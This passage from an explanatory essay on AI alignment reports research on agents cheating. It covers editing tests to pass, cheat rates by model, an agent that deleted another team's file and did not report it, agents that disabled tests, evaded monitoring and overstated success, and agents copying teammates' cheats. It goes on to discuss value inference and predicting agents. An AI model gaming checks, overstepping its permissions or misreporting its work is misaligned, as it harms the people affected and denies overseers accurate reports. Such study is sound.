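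The evidence also comes from a single training run of a model released in 2025, mostly on short tasks. A released model would have had safety training. The gap also doesn't show whether the late version pursued high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users, it identified the right party in most cases, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader.

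### How often agents cheat

A model that aims mainly for a high score may cheat to get it. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, gave Højmark and colleagues a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by editing them. On one of the coding-style choices, the test-editing version favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

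In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
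| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating in the paper includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it.

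All these models follow written instructions well, so differences in understanding probably don't explain most of the nearly eightyfold difference between the top and bottom of the table. Any single case could still be a misunderstanding, since the rates don't show why an agent acted as it did. The agent may not have noticed that the other team needed the file, or may have thought that freeing up space mattered more.

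A low rate is just as hard to interpret, because a model that aimed only for a high score and predicted that graders would punish cheating would also rank near the top of the table. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified a conflict between grader and user as a test. One of them sided with the user because it predicted that graders would reward that.

Stating the rules outright makes misunderstanding less likely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of the original cheating may have come from doubt about what was allowed, but the threat of failure would also deter a model whose only goal was to pass. Eight models cheated even under the strictest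 instructions, and some warnings made four models cheat more.

In the clearest cases, an agent states the rule itself before breaking it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable certain tests and then quietly disabled them. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of overstating success. Other models may not see anything wrong with what they did, or may not admit it. When the UK's AI Security Institute questioned models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

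How often an agent cheats also depends on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Many copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A developer who tested each agent separately would have missed this.

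### Clickbait and other judgment calls

Armstrong thinks inferences about what people want will also fail in new conditions, even if the AI making them isn't trying to cheat, because the empathy module people share is reliable only in typical situations.

His example is a program that detects clickbait. The programmers collect examples of clickbait, train a neural network on them, and adjust its settings until the results look right. To them this feels like ordinary debugging. But clickbait is an article that people are likely to click on and would not really want to read, and records of clicks don't show what people really want to read. The programmers judge that themselves when they choose the examples, and again when they decide that the results look right.

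Armstrong doesn't object to training a network on programmers' judgments of what counts as clickbait, as long as people mostly agree on them. He worries that the network learns the programmers' verdicts without the ability they used to reach them, so it will do badly on unfamiliar material. Suppose the programmers trained it on celebrity headlines, and an AI now writes a separate news page for each reader. Someone might read their whole page, enjoy it, and afterwards wish they had gone to bed instead. The programmers might well disagree about whether that page is clickbait, and the network couldn't work out the answer from the celebrity headlines.

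When a reader asked how he knew that such programs would generalise badly, Armstrong answered that chess masters had not found it easy to write chess programs, and that those programs could not play other games. The reader suggested a closer comparison, a program that learns to give teaching games by watching a master play against students. Armstrong wondered how it would respond to an opponent who gave away a knight. He agreed that an experiment would be useful, so his claim about generalisation is still a prediction.

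### Working out new values from old ones

People sometimes judge unfamiliar cases with great confidence. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes being sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, despite never having met the cousin. This judgment doesn't require having seen how the cousin reacts to scorpions, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health, and almost everyone values their health.

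De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are less complex than they look, because people want most things for the sake of something else. He gives the value of an outcome *o* as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values the outcome in itself, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is the difference they expect it to make through some other outcome *x*. Suppose Miriam puts the value of having flu at −10 and of avoiding it at 0, and thinks that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is

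$$(-10 \times 0.05) - (-10 \times 0.20) = 1.5.$$

Suppose a woman values protection from a disease at 1.5 and minds the sore arm from the vaccine by 0.5. Getting vaccinated is then worth 1 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth −0.5 and she wouldn't do it. The same calculation would work for a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, by contrast, might infer from her visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

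This method is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need a separate lesson for every new situation. De Font-Reaulx is also right that it covers unprecedented catastrophes, the cases that most worry people about powerful AI. But scorpions and catastrophes are bad for nearly everything a person values, so nobody has to weigh one value against another. The method also depends on a normative assumption, that people are reasonably good at pursuing their basic values.

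The widow is a harder case. For forty years she loved spending the evening talking with her husband. She only ever had those conversations with him, so her choices could not show how much she valued the conversation and how much she valued the fact that it was him. If an evening was worth 10 to her, the conversation could have accounted for 9 and the fact that it was him for 1, or the reverse. The AI imitation offers the conversation without him. Someone who knew every choice she had ever made would not know whether to offer it to her, and she might not know whether she wanted it until she tried it.

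### Same past, different future

Predicting AI systems is difficult for a similar reason. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can say about how an agent will act in new conditions. They simplify the problem by assuming that the observer knows the agent's goal, and that the agent always does what it thinks best and knows the effects of its actions in the old conditions.

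Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B. Their numbers work out as follows:

| | Healthy blood pressure | Unhealthy blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| Do well on A | 1 of the 2 | 1 of the 3 |
| Do well on B | Both | 1 of the 3 |

B is better overall, so the AI chooses B. Now doctors also give everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The AI might believe that, with this drug, B would help two of the three patients on the right and A would help none of them. B would then help four patients in five and A would help one. Or the AI might believe that A would help all three and B none. A would then help four patients in five and B would help two. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

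The observer can be more certain if the new conditions were already common. With the same success rates, if more than two-thirds of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, B would be the better choice whatever the AI believed about the others. Bellot and colleagues prove a general rule for exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. A developer could use it to show that an agent will not take some dangerous action in conditions slightly different from those in testing, but it gives less assurance as conditions differ more from those in testing.

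This is the reverse of the problem in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, since Bellot and colleagues' observer knows what the agent wants but can't tell what it will do. De Font-Reaulx's method faces both problems, because it requires knowing what a person values and what they believe about how a new situation would turn out. An AI can at least ask people about their values and beliefs.

### Whose reading counts?

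Armstrong advised the clickbait programmers to check whether people's judgments vary widely in the area they are working on. Suppose a man reads celebrity gossip every night. The programmers think he would rather not, he says he enjoys it, and his sister says it makes him miserable. When people disagree like this, the programmers' judgment usually prevails in practice, because they chose the examples.

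A person's own view of what they want seems to have the best claim to guide an AI, but people can be wrong about what is good for them by their own standards. De Font-Reaulx ends with a smoker who wrongly believes that smoking is almost harmless and would stop if they knew better. He asks whether an AI should help them smoke, and leaves the question open. This smoker is one of the easier cases, because the AI could tell them the facts and let them decide. That wouldn't help someone who already knows the facts and smokes every day while wishing to quit, because their wish to smoke conflicts with their wish to quit and neither rests on a mistake.

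Taking a vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the voters share, and it hides disagreement. If 60 out of 100 people call an article clickbait and the programmers train the detector on the majority view, it will hide the article from everyone, including readers who agree with the other 40. The programmers could instead record the split, hide only what nearly everybody calls clickbait, and let readers choose their own setting for the rest.

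Separate settings work for headlines because each reader can have a different page, but they can't resolve the family's disagreement over the 72-year-old cancer patient's treatment, because the doctor can follow only one plan. Barnett's standard, the judgment of an ordinary person, doesn't resolve it either, since the daughter and the relatives who disagree with her are all ordinary people.
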